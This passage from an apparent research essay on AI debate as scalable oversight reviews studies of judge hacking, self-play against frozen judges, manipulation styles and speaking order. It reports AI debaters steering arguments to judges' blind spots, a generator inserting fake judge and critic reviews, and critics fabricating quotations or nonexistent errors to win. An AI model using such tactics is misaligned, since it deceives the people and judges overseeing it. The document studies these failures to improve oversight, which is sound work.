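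AI judges' errors can run mainly in one direction. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, approvals of bad answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 experimental conditions. With one pair of models on 120 logic puzzles, the judge was wrong 8.3% of the time after a debate, and all of its errors were approvals of wrong answers. The critic had reduced the number of errors but not removed the lean toward approval, which favored a proposer with a wrong answer over its critic. The weakest pair of models split its errors more evenly, so not all AI judges share this lean.

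### When a dispute can end at the judge's blind spot

The narrowing procedure that lets a weak judge settle a huge dispute also lets a dishonest debater choose where the dispute ends. In the earlier prime-counting debate, Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes up to 16. If the judge is convinced that 9 is prime, Alice can put her extra prime in the range 9–16, then in 9–12, then in 9–10, and finally at 9 itself. Bob challenges the half containing the error every time but still loses, even though the judge is right about the other fifteen numbers. A dishonest Bob could also exploit a blind spot. If Alice gave the true count and the judge believed that 13 was not prime, Bob would steer the debate to 13.

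In a dispute about arithmetic, the honest advocate can recover by pointing out that 9 is 3 × 3, but may have no further evidence to offer when the last step of the argument is the judge's reaction to the idea of a copied mind.

Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning a debate by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) sketched an analysis in which matched debaters steer their arguments towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. He discussed the danger at more length with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), where "recursive" refers to this step-by-step narrowing. According to Carro and colleagues, the three show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The three also argue that a judge should be assessed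 by worst-case accuracy across all the claims a debater could steer towards, rather than by average accuracy.

Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial defence in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He models the human judge as an oracle that answers small questions and gets at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of them wrong, though nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also pick any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total and change the human's answers to them as he pleases. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any changes Bob could make. The human's real errors are one of the sets Bob could have picked, so an argument that survives his changes should also survive those errors.

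Suppose ε is 1%, and one in 500 of the questions that people ordinarily face is about copies of a mind. Those questions make up 0.2% of the total, well within Bob's allowance, so he can overwrite every answer about copying. Alice then has to build her case from what people think about twins, anaesthesia, promises and animals. If she can't, she loses, even if people's answers about copying were right. The rule makes a win for Alice much more trustworthy but a loss much less informative.

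Irving warns that the scheme is misleading until someone specifies what ε is a fraction of. It could be a fraction of the questions people normally receive or of the questions trained debaters put to the judge, and the two sets could be very different. Debaters might choose nearly all of their questions from the 1% that people get wrong, so a judge who is 99% accurate in ordinary life could be wrong most of the time in a debate.

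If the organisers knew what the natural questions were and trusted most human answers to them, Irving suggests they could run the debate like this:

1. Alice and Bob receive the question.
2. The organisers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, whose job is to say which human answers he would reject.
3. They test Cliff on a random sample of natural questions, to check that he doesn't reject more than the allowed fraction.
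4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may replace the human's answer whenever Cliff rejects it.

Cliff always restarts from the same saved state, so he can't change his standards to suit how the debate is going. But he must have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid that.

Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide on ε when many of the questions people would want answered have no source of true answers to compare with. He also offered a pessimistic analogy, though he doubted how far it applied. In it, an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop replaces the human, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny share of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice then has to prove the result without the oracle's help. Questions about digital minds could be similar, since the more unusual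 a question is, the more easily Bob can overwrite everything relevant to it within his allowance.

Irving gave two replies. Where more time, expertise and teamwork make people's answers more accurate, researchers can roughly estimate ε by comparing quick answers with careful ones. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". On a moral question, the first reply amounts to the endorsement test, because it measures how often people would revise a quick answer after thinking longer. It therefore has the same problem, which is that thinking longer can lead to different conclusions.

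Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes their errors in a predictable direction. This seems the most serious difficulty for the panel. If ε is the error rate of people nobody is trying to fool, two superhuman persuaders might raise it.

### When only one side uses a manipulative style

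In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, rewriting one side in a manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side. The study's design suggests that the style probably caused the shift. Each debate had six speeches, and both debaters drew on the same story and had instructions not to invent facts. The opening speeches were identical in every version, and the researchers rewrote only the chosen side's later ones. Participants had to wait a minimum time before moving on from each speech, and they earned $4.50 plus 50 cents for naming the right culprit.

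| Style | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Planted first impression | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Technical jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect alone, and they showed no sign of differing from one another. The evidence supports a general susceptibility to manipulation, but it doesn't identify which style to guard against. Most people didn't notice the manipulation; 30% identified the manipulated side and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Screening the debates probably enlarged the effect, since the study included a rewritten version only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

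Only one side used a style in any debate, so the result shows that judges are susceptible to these styles but doesn't test whether the effects cancel when both sides use them. All four styles were also open to either debater. Anyone can talk longer or add jargon, so two matched advocates have the best chance of neutralising biases of this kind. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, because it is difficult to manipulate through text alone. That bias would give an opening only to the advocate whose side the judge already favours.

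The missing experiment would use four versions of each debate, with the style on neither side, only on the culprit's accuser, only on the other debater, and on both. Researchers would need about 1,600 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the version with the style on both sides and the one with it on neither. Liu and colleagues had planned on 20 readers for each of their four unmanipulated debates.

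Biasing the readers would also be useful. Half could read that the innocent suspect is a much-loved teacher, and half that he is a rude drifter, with the evidence unchanged. If the bias merely persists, the drifter should lose some votes in all four versions. If skilled advocates exploit it, he should lose the most when both sides use every trick they have. The debaters should also be free to answer each other's tricks.

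Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might be an easy safeguard. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But careful readers may prefer physical evidence anyway, so this doesn't prove that telling people to focus on it would help. For a moral question, the nearest equivalent might be to ask each panellist which claim she is relying on before she votes.

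### The same model on both sides

Carro and colleagues come closer to a balanced contest. The same model argued both sides, and about half the judges began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept a claim that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The debater with the false claim had to argue in line with the false belief. Debate still raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and it corrected far more wrong beliefs than it introduced.

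This is a success against prior belief, though a fairly weak kind of belief, since few people have much of their identity invested in supersonic aircraft. The debaters also didn't know what their judge believed, so neither could look for ways to exploit those beliefs, as the panel's advocates would. There was some sign that judges gained lasting understanding. When the final question concerned a related claim instead of the one just debated, accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, nearly the same as for the debated claim, although in this smaller comparison it was not distinguishable from guessing.

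With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the results looked quite different. The researchers planted a true or a false belief through the model's instructions.

| Protocol | Planted belief | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Debate | False | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Consultancy | True | 92% | 75% |
| Consultancy | False | 11% | 21% |

Debate moved the judge towards whatever belief it had started with, and consultancy moved it away. The additive model suggests that consultancy did this because an unopposed consultant pushes some judges towards the truth and others away from it, which brings average accuracy closer to 50%. The result therefore need not mean that a single adviser is a better cure for prejudice. Suppose a judge leans towards the truth by 1.4, and a consultant can push by 1.4, towards the truth in half the runs and away from it in the other half.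 When the consultant agrees with the judge, the judge keeps its view almost every time, and when the consultant disagrees, the judge is right 50% of the time. The average is 75%, exactly the figure observed for judges with a true belief. The same push would bring judges with a false belief to about 29% correct, somewhat above the 21% that Carro and colleagues found.

Two equally strong advocates should cancel out in a debate and leave the judge at its starting figures, and Sonnet 4 ended close to them. Most of this result is therefore what cancellation predicts for a biased judge. The small remaining movement looks like amplification of the bias. In the model's units, the lean grew from 1.24 to 1.45, while the pull of the truth fell from 0.12 to 0.05. These shifts rest on few cases, a net change of four judgements in one group and ten in the other, out of about 200 each. But the pattern is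 probably not an accident, because it appeared again when several copies of Sonnet 4 later sat as panels of three. There, the debate alone raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with a true belief and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with a false one.

Not all the other models behaved like Sonnet 4. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%, and also improved those with a true belief. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash improved in both groups too, though Gemini 3 Flash improved only slightly overall. GPT-5.2 did behave like Sonnet 4, and the accuracy of its judges with a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Debate did not significantly improve three small open models under any method of planting beliefs. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% with no planted belief, which looks more like confusion than prejudice.

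"Bias" is a questionable word for what these models had. They were told to answer authentically from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find these instructions conflicting. As the debate supplied better arguments for its assigned view, Sonnet 4 may have been following its role more faithfully, without any failure of judgement. The human judges improved, and those who believed something false had no assigned role to maintain.

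The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested beliefs that matter more to those who hold them. Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. GPT-4o played both debaters, and the judges could question either one.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
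| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. The judges' views made more difference in consultancy, where there was only one adviser. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates, while sceptics did about equally well under both protocols.

The two groups started out almost equally accurate, however. Their differences over the pandemic had little effect on their overall accuracy on these claims, so the experiment is weaker evidence about strong prejudice than its subject suggests. The judges' confidence in their first answers may be more revealing. When judges began with a wrong answer, debate corrected it 61.5% of the time if they had little confidence in it, 50% if they had moderate confidence, and 33.3% if they had strong confidence. Consultancy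 corrected more of the strongly confident judges' wrong answers, 41.9%, though that gap could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also saw somewhat larger gains among people who began less confident, but that difference could be chance too. A balanced debate will probably do least to move a panellist who arrives certain that machines can't suffer.

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a persona and 70.1% for the humans. So instructing a model to hold a belief can coincide with better judgement in one experiment and worse judgement in another, which is another reason not to treat AI judges as stand-ins for a citizen panel.

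Letting judges check claims themselves doesn't reliably overcome a bias either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed 106 people an AI system's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and an invented language, and gave them time to research each answer online. Half also got guidance from the system on what to look up. The guidance didn't help overall, and after their research both groups were more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. Knowing that a system is usually right seems to affect what people find when they check its answers.

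Two matched advocates remove part of that problem, because the panellist can't defer to both. The problem would return if she learned which side the systems take when nobody assigns them one. An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that seeing both cases is not enough. People who could question an AI system were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw a one-turn argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The system alone was right 75% of the time. The experiment did not test a full debate with replies.

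### What a panel of judges can correct

Voudouris proposes debate before a jury as a partial remedy for judge hacking, but warns that combining jurors' votes can amplify an error they share.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of a human panel's majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any protocol. Weighting made sense because the more confident judges were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards.

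When AI judges shared a bias, in panels made entirely of copies of Sonnet 4, voting brought no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. Forcing a panel to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges held the true belief. Under forced consensus, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Discussion therefore undid part of the debate's effect, but it did so by making judges conform to each other, regardless of which side was right.

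Mixed panels of seven, with different models playing people of different backgrounds, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so the result doesn't show which helped. Different models alone may not be enough. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from its five most accurate small AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

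The citizen panel should therefore include people who disagree about machines, and the organisers should collect private votes before anyone looks for consensus. That might be enough on many questions. But all fifteen panellists are humans who have never been copied, paused or run on servers, and if that biases people against digital minds, no selection of citizens will balance it. Adding AI jurors might balance it, but they could be biased the other way. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI systems, each arguing an assigned side, the people's accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but chance could explain either increase.

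## What happens when two copies of a model are trained against each other

The debaters in most of these experiments had never practised on their judge, whereas the citizen panel's advocates would have practised a great deal because their makers want them to win. The closest existing test is self-play before a frozen judge, which stays the same while the debaters learn.

### How training finds a judge's weak points

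In the version that recent experiments use, the two copies play different roles.

1. The generator answers a question and explains its reasoning.
2. The critic argues that the answer is wrong.
3. The judge, a weaker model, decides whether the answer is right.
4. If the judge approves the answer, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. If not, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0.
5. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned more in each role.

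Nobody tells the model which answers are correct. Its only reward is the judge's verdict, so fooling the judge brings the same reward as being right and is often easier.

Suppose a generator works without a critic and is right 70% of the time. The judge approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so its average reward is 0.72. If it learns enough mathematics to be right 75% of the time, its reward rises to 0.75. If it instead learns a confident phrase that raises approval of wrong answers to 50%, its reward rises to 0.78. The phrase increases the reward by twice as much as the mathematics. It also reduces the gain from learning more mathematics, because the approval rate for right answers is now 40 percentage points higher than for wrong ones, down from 60.

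A trick of this kind also works on questions the model has never seen. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared training on a judge's verdicts with training on an answer key. The model trained on the answer key scored much higher on problems it had practised than on new ones, and this gap was far smaller when the model was trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

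The critic is meant to discourage such tricks, because it gets more reward for exposing them. Irving and colleagues expected self-play to keep both sides improving, because each debater's gains make the other's task harder. But a critic can also get its reward by talking the judge out of a correct answer, so training can reinforce arguments that mislead the judge into rejecting correct answers as well as accepting wrong ones.

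### Earlier experiments with assigned sides

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) pushed debaters to win without training any model. Two copies of a model defended assigned answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Each debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The judge couldn't read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

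| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In terms of the additive model, the force of the debaters' reasons grew faster with skill than any push towards the wrong answer. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. The debate result is probably the best evidence for the optimistic view of equally matched advocates. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer made a weak case, often by choosing quotations poorly, which more skill might fix.

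However, the result depended heavily on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which its answer was right.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate on a similar task. They rewarded each debater according to the judge's confidence in its side. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not produce a similar gain.

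Showing the judge a case for each answer, written by consultants who never saw each other's arguments, closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. Much of debate's advantage on this task therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, and less of it from rebuttal. But debate was the only format in which the judge became more accurate as the speakers became more skilled.

A gullible judge can also make consultancy look unnecessarily bad. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, reports that an AI judge in earlier work believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so they trained their judge on human verdicts before making the comparison.

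The 2026 experiments made three main changes to the older designs: the generator chooses its own answer, the judge sees everything the debaters see, and the researchers measure whether the generator's answers improve as well as whether the judge can assess them. The older designs are closer to the citizen panel in one respect, because both assign each advocate a side, but the newer ones put far more pressure on the judge.

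### One model as generator and critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each answer, so if the generator won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

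Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared some problems flawed, and inserted passages written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

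In one problem, a boss adds nine letters, in order, to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunchtime a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator counted 2⁷ = 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be on the pile. This leaves out that letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. The correct answer is 704. The generator had also filled its solution with made-up reviews, including "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part. The judge repeated the faulty argument and approved the solution.

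When Kenton and colleagues added a critic, with a limit of 50 to 150 words, the impersonation did not develop. The judge's verdicts also stayed about as closely related to the truth, whereas without a critic that relationship had steadily weakened.

| What the generator trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% |
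| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The gain is only 2 points, and it is based on three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the correct answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

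The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because, on a question with no answer key, nobody can tell when a generator has started to fool its judge and training should stop.

Some of the critic's arguments were sound. In one debate, the generator found a minimum by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that it couldn't, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another debate, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself, and the judge checked and rejected the charge.

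Training also made the critic less candid. Early on it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One set of instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest case against them. After training, critics given either set behaved the same way, because both earned more reward when the judge rejected the answer. Telling the citizen panel's advocates to be fair would probably achieve little if their training had rewarded them only for winning.

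### When the critic could write as much as it liked

Kenton and colleagues got almost the opposite result in preliminary runs without a word limit. The critic exploited the judge's bias toward length by writing longer and longer attacks, and soon won on almost every problem. They conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players. The main experiment worked because they had first found a suitable restriction.

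A critic that always wins makes the verdict useless. If the generator is right on 70 problems out of 100 and the critic wins 95, the judge must have rejected at least 65 correct answers.

The two players had identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so neither was more intelligent or knew more mathematics. But the generator has to commit to one answer and get every important step right, while the critic only has to make the judge doubt one of those steps. The critic also sees the solution before it writes, and in this format the generator can't reply. Length can't fully explain the critic's advantage, since the generator's solution had no word limit either. The judge was evidently easier to sway with a long attack than with a long solution, though the experiment doesn't show why.

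This is the uneven weakness from the earlier model, where equal skill makes the imbalance worse. Swapping the two copies would be fair to both but wouldn't help correct answers. If the generator is right 74% of the time, a perfect judge should let it win 74% of the time, so a fifty-fifty record isn't the right target either.

A word limit reduced the imbalance, but it leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated. Equal limits can also disadvantage a side that needs more evidence to overcome a judge's bias, as they did in Froeb and Kobayashi's jury model. Liu and colleagues' detective debates suggest that people may also favour longer arguments, so the panel's organisers would face the same trade-off.

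In a concurrent experiment with a similar design, the critic did learn to fool the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, its generator became more accurate during training even as the critic won with spurious objections. That experiment used easier mathematics, which its model could already do well, and limited how long the model could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, but they have no detailed explanation of why their own judge wasn't fooled, so it isn't clear whether those differences mattered.

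A generator can improve even when its judge is being fooled. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) points out that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose the critic's bluster makes the judge reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. A right answer is still four times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. But if 70% of the answers are right, the judge's verdicts are correct only 42.5% of the time. It would be correct 70% of the time if it ignored the debate and approved every answer.

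A company that uses debate for training can discard such verdicts, but the government wants the citizen panel's verdict. So if a debate-trained model becomes more accurate, that is weak evidence that a panel listening to such models would decide well.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues also handicapped the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words, so it could seldom solve a problem alone. The critic responded by regularly making up quotations from the generator's solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question, and it emphasised these claims with bold type and capitals. The judge had the real solution and could have checked the quotations against it, but it was easily swayed.

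The researchers then let the generator reply to the critic. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when the generator could reply, less reliable with a critic but no reply, and least reliable with no critic. The generator's accuracy followed the same order, and with a reply it nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with a critic alone. In preliminary tests, the extra turn didn't help the normal judge, apparently because one critique had already kept its judgement steady.

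The generator also used bold type, capitals and accusations in its replies, yet the judge now paid more attention to the mathematics. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to rhetoric cancelling out, since both sides used the same crude devices and the verdicts improved. It isn't a clean test, because the reply also added information. In one debate, the critic vaguely urged the judge to inspect a piece of calculus, and the generator restated the derivation and explained why it was sound. The reply also gave the generator the last word, which may have helped by itself.

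In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to produce convincing wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Over time it ignored the instruction, solved the problems correctly, and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as a generator with normal instructions. Correct mathematics was evidently the easier way to win, so sound reasoning influenced this judge's decisions.

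Training to win made the generator more honest, but it did not do the same for a critic with similar instructions. With the weakened judge, the critic kept reporting arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge kept accepting them. The generator still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

The researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to argue for the truth if rewarded for it. They froze the generator and used the correct answers to train the critic on two tasks. The critic learned fairly well to say whether a solution was right, but it made slow progress in learning to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely, or its decisions may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from. An advocate can know the truth and still have trouble persuading the judge of it, so doubling both advocates'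 knowledge won't necessarily make their arguments twice as persuasive.

### Whether training the critic helps

If the contest improves verdicts because both sides keep adapting, a trained critic should help more than an untrained one. Arcadia Alignment tested this with a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, over 52,000 pieces of text at a cost of about $500. The researchers could make the generator stronger by choosing the solutions the judge rated highest, and separately make the critic stronger by choosing the critiques that damaged a solution most.

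The study used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Selecting programs by the judge's approval alone raised that approval, but fewer programs worked. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programs and the proofs. Adding a reply to the critic helped further on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the generator more time to think worked better than debate.

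However, choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy overall, and ordinary critiques gave most of the benefit. This fits *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where critics with no debate training helped if they were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. A follow-up comment on the Arcadia post found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest critique added little except on programs with a reply. Ten competent critics might therefore help the citizen panel more than one brilliant critic, though nobody has tried this with people.

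Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia's generator could only choose among 50 solutions it had already written, so it may never have found the tricks that defeat a fixed critic. A generator in full training can keep looking for them. The Arcadia researchers say that stronger critics might matter only once the generator has learned to exploit ordinary ones. With their small sample, they could also have missed a modest benefit.

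One pair of critiques from the Arcadia experiment shows what the selection rewarded. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and a proposed program used a wrong formula. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre point with two neighbours, calculated that the answer should be 6, and found that the formula also gave 6. The judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. In a stronger critique, the critic used the same network, said that the answer should be 4, and presented the mismatch as proof of an error. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

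The true answer is 5. The first step always reaches one neighbour, and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its figure was also wrong. The judge reached the correct verdict because a critic confidently stated a precise but false number. If the formula had been correct, the same kind of critique could have led the judge to reject it.

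### What changes when the judges are people and the question is moral

All of the 2026 experiments used tasks with definite answers. A panellist who hears a spurious objection to an equation can check it by working through the algebra, but she has no similar way to check B's claim that a copied mind's pain counts for less. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments. Correct mathematics won often enough that a generator stopped following its instruction to lie, but nobody knows whether the better side of a moral question has a similar advantage.

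The judges were also AI models, from the same family as the debaters or at least trained in broadly similar ways. Human judges probably don't mistake a debater's imitation of them for their own opinion, but they get tired, feel pity and care what the other panellists think. Training on human verdicts would reward advocates for exploiting those weaknesses instead. It would take far more verdicts than fifteen citizens can supply, so a company would probably train against AI imitations of citizens. Khan and colleagues found that debaters selected to please one AI judge also did better with others, so some of what an advocate learned from an imitation might carry over to the real panel.

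The debaters were not superhuman. The Gemini generator solved about three-quarters of its competition problems, and its judge could solve two-thirds without help. The citizen panel would face a far larger gap in ability, which could improve the critic's real objections but could equally make its false ones harder to detect. The experiments with a weakened judge come closest to this situation, and in them the critic turned to fabrication even though the debaters were no more capable than before.

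Kenton and colleagues could detect judge hacking only because they knew the correct answers. The panel's organisers could run a similar test before the real panel met. The same two advocates would argue factual questions with known but obscure answers in front of a separate group of citizens, and would be trained further between rounds. If the citizens' accuracy held steady or rose, that would be some reassurance about the factual half of the dispute over digital minds. If it fell, the organisers would have reason to shorten the speeches, add a reply or use weaker advocates.

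## The effect of speaking first or last

An extra reply, like the one Kenton and colleagues gave their generator, also changes who has the last word. Unless both advocates speak at once, one must open and the other must close, and that order alone can give identical advocates different chances of winning. The closing speaker can make claims that nobody answers. The opening speaker can shape how the panel hears everything that follows, and in the extreme case might leave the panel unable to judge.

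### Claims that nobody answers

The advocate who speaks last can make claims that its opponent has no turn left to correct. For example, Advocate B could end by falsely telling the panel that the laboratory behind A's best experiment withdrew its results last week. The last speaker also gets more chances to rebut. If the advocates alternate and give three speeches each, the last speaker can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two.

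A contest with two speeches shows how much speaking order could matter. The panellist is neutral and the reasons are balanced, so r and b are both zero. Each advocate's speech has the same push, m, and each advocate can halve the effect of anything its opponent has already said. The closer therefore reduces the opener's push to m/2, while its own stays at m because the opener had nothing to rebut.

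| Push of each speech | Opener wins | Closer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 54% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

If speaking last gives an advocate a push of 0.2, about what Liu and colleagues measured for a manipulative style, the order barely matters. With a push of 5, the order decides nearly every contest between identical advocates. Good reasons don't help much at that level. If they favour A by 1, A still wins only 7% of the time when it speaks first, and almost always when it speaks last.

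The opener, A, can reduce the gap by answering objections in advance, but an equally skilled B can then raise one that A had no time to answer. The organisers could also ban new facts from the closing speeches, as Liu and colleagues did in their detective debates, where the final rebuttals could reinterpret the evidence but not add to it. This rule would stop B from inventing a withdrawn experiment, but B could still end on a memorable image.

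### When order would not matter

Economists have asked whether order would still matter if the judge were perfectly rational. In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) studied advisers who take turns choosing tests whose results a decision maker will see. Each adviser knows which tests the earlier ones chose, and the decision maker updates her beliefs correctly on all the results. The last adviser can add a test and nobody can respond, so the earlier advisers have to choose tests that will leave the decision maker with beliefs the last adviser doesn't want to change.

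In one of Li and Norman's examples, swapping two advisers changes what the decision maker learns. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that digital minds can suffer. In one order, the opening adviser reveals the whole truth, because otherwise the closing adviser would bring about a result that the opening adviser likes less. In the other order, she has a 40% chance of becoming certain that they can suffer and a 60% chance of ending up 67% sure, a level the closing adviser has no reason to change.

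Those two advisers are not strict opponents, though. Li and Norman also show that the decision maker learns everything, whatever the order of speaking, if, whenever she would otherwise stay uncertain, at least one adviser prefers that she learn the truth. The panel's advocates would meet this condition if each cared only about winning. If a panellist thought A and B equally likely to be right and was about to vote for A, B would be sure to lose that vote. Revealing the full truth would give B an even chance, so B would reveal it.

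*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reaches a similar but qualified result for opponents in general. When they take turns, full revelation is always a possible outcome. But in one example with three possible states of the world, part of the truth may stay hidden whoever goes first, while simultaneous moves would always reveal all of it.

Speaking order should matter little to a perfectly rational judge deciding a yes-or-no question who hears only evidence she can trust and understand. In Li and Norman's model, extra rounds of rebuttal also add almost nothing, because an advocate can put everything into a single turn. They suggest that real courts need several rounds because one argument can convey only a limited amount, or because the parties know different things. These same limits also give the last speaker an advantage.

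Moving later has another advantage when effort can't be recovered. Deng, Fu and colleagues, in *Contests with Sequential Entry and Incomplete Information*, analysed a contest in which the largest effort wins and even the losers can't recover theirs. Later contestants always expect a larger payoff because they can see what the earlier ones did, and so avoid wasting effort on a contest they can't win or using far more than they need to. Similarly, B could wait to hear which of A's points were well received and spend its limited time on those.

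### How people weigh early and late arguments

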